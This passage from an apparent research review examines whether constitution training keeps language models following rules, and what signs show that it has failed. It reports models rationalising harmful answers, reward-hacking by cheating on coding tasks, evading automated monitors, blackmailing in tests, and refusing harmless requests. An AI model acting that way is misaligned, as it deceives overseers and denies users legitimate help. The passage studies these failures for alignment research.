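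The trained models retained the rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was only 34% for the original model after training with the same rewards. Learning the rules had apparently also helped the models produce justifications for breaking them.

A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the trained models learned to cheat on them too. But on written tasks unlike the rewarded ones, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the effects of a constitution last through reinforcement learning that doesn't reward breaking it. Some of the effect also survives rewards that work against the training, mainly in behaviour that isn't rewarded.

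The study also casts doubt on how much explaining rules helps. Li and colleagues had found that explanations reduced how often one model twisted its rules to justify harm from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it only to 12%. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions with and without reasons and found little difference. However, they trained only one model on each constitution, and their reasons were odd: the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A better moral argument might have had more effect.

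### Signs that the training has failed

Average scores can hide several problems, so a developer should check for each of these:

- **The model recites the rules without applying them.** The version that followed the charter 13% of the time discussed and endorsed it in chat about as much as the version that followed it 90% of the time. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the profitable crew anyway.
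- **It follows only the rules that post-training demonstrated.** When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without working through a case.
- **It improves only on familiar tests.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues.
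- **It describes the values as someone else's.** After training on the constitution documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.
- **It breaks rules where this is harder to detect.** After the rewards for cheating, automated monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats on one set of programming tasks than of the original model's.
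- **It becomes less useful.** The combined adapters that Lowet and Kurzeja tested raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and made the model worse at coding and using tools.

### What remains untested for laws and scriptures

These studies provide little evidence about inherited texts such as laws and scriptures. A constitution for an AI model is written in modern prose for the model's own situation, often with reasons, and the developer can rewrite it if it works poorly. Laws and scriptures were written for people, and readers dispute their meaning. They are also already in the web crawl, along with commentary and criticism, so a developer who trained on them would be changing their weight in the data rather than adding new texts. The Buddhist ideas in Li and colleagues' constitution come closest to an inherited source, but they were a modern adaptation for one purpose.

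Prohibitions may be especially hard for models to learn. Baines and colleagues cite research in which models failed to learn negations from training documents. If that also happens with moral rules, documents based on a list of commandments could make the model more familiar with the forbidden acts without teaching it to avoid them.

Language models also wrote most of the training documents and many of the test questions, and they graded many of the answers. In the study of contrary rewards, Claude models generated the data, supplied some of the rewards and scored most of the tests. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the main measurements with other judges and got similar results, but different models can make the same mistakes. Baines and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by having a simple program calculate the right crew. They could do this only because the charter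 gives exactly one answer in every case that has a qualified crew, which is not true of most laws or of any scripture.

A fair test on an inherited text would need human graders who know the tradition, like the scholars who built NADA. Researchers could generate one set of documents from a body of law and a matching set from a neutral handbook, then train two otherwise identical models, one on each set. Lawyers who didn't know which model was which would grade both on new cases, including some where a court had overruled the older law and some where the lawyers disagreed.
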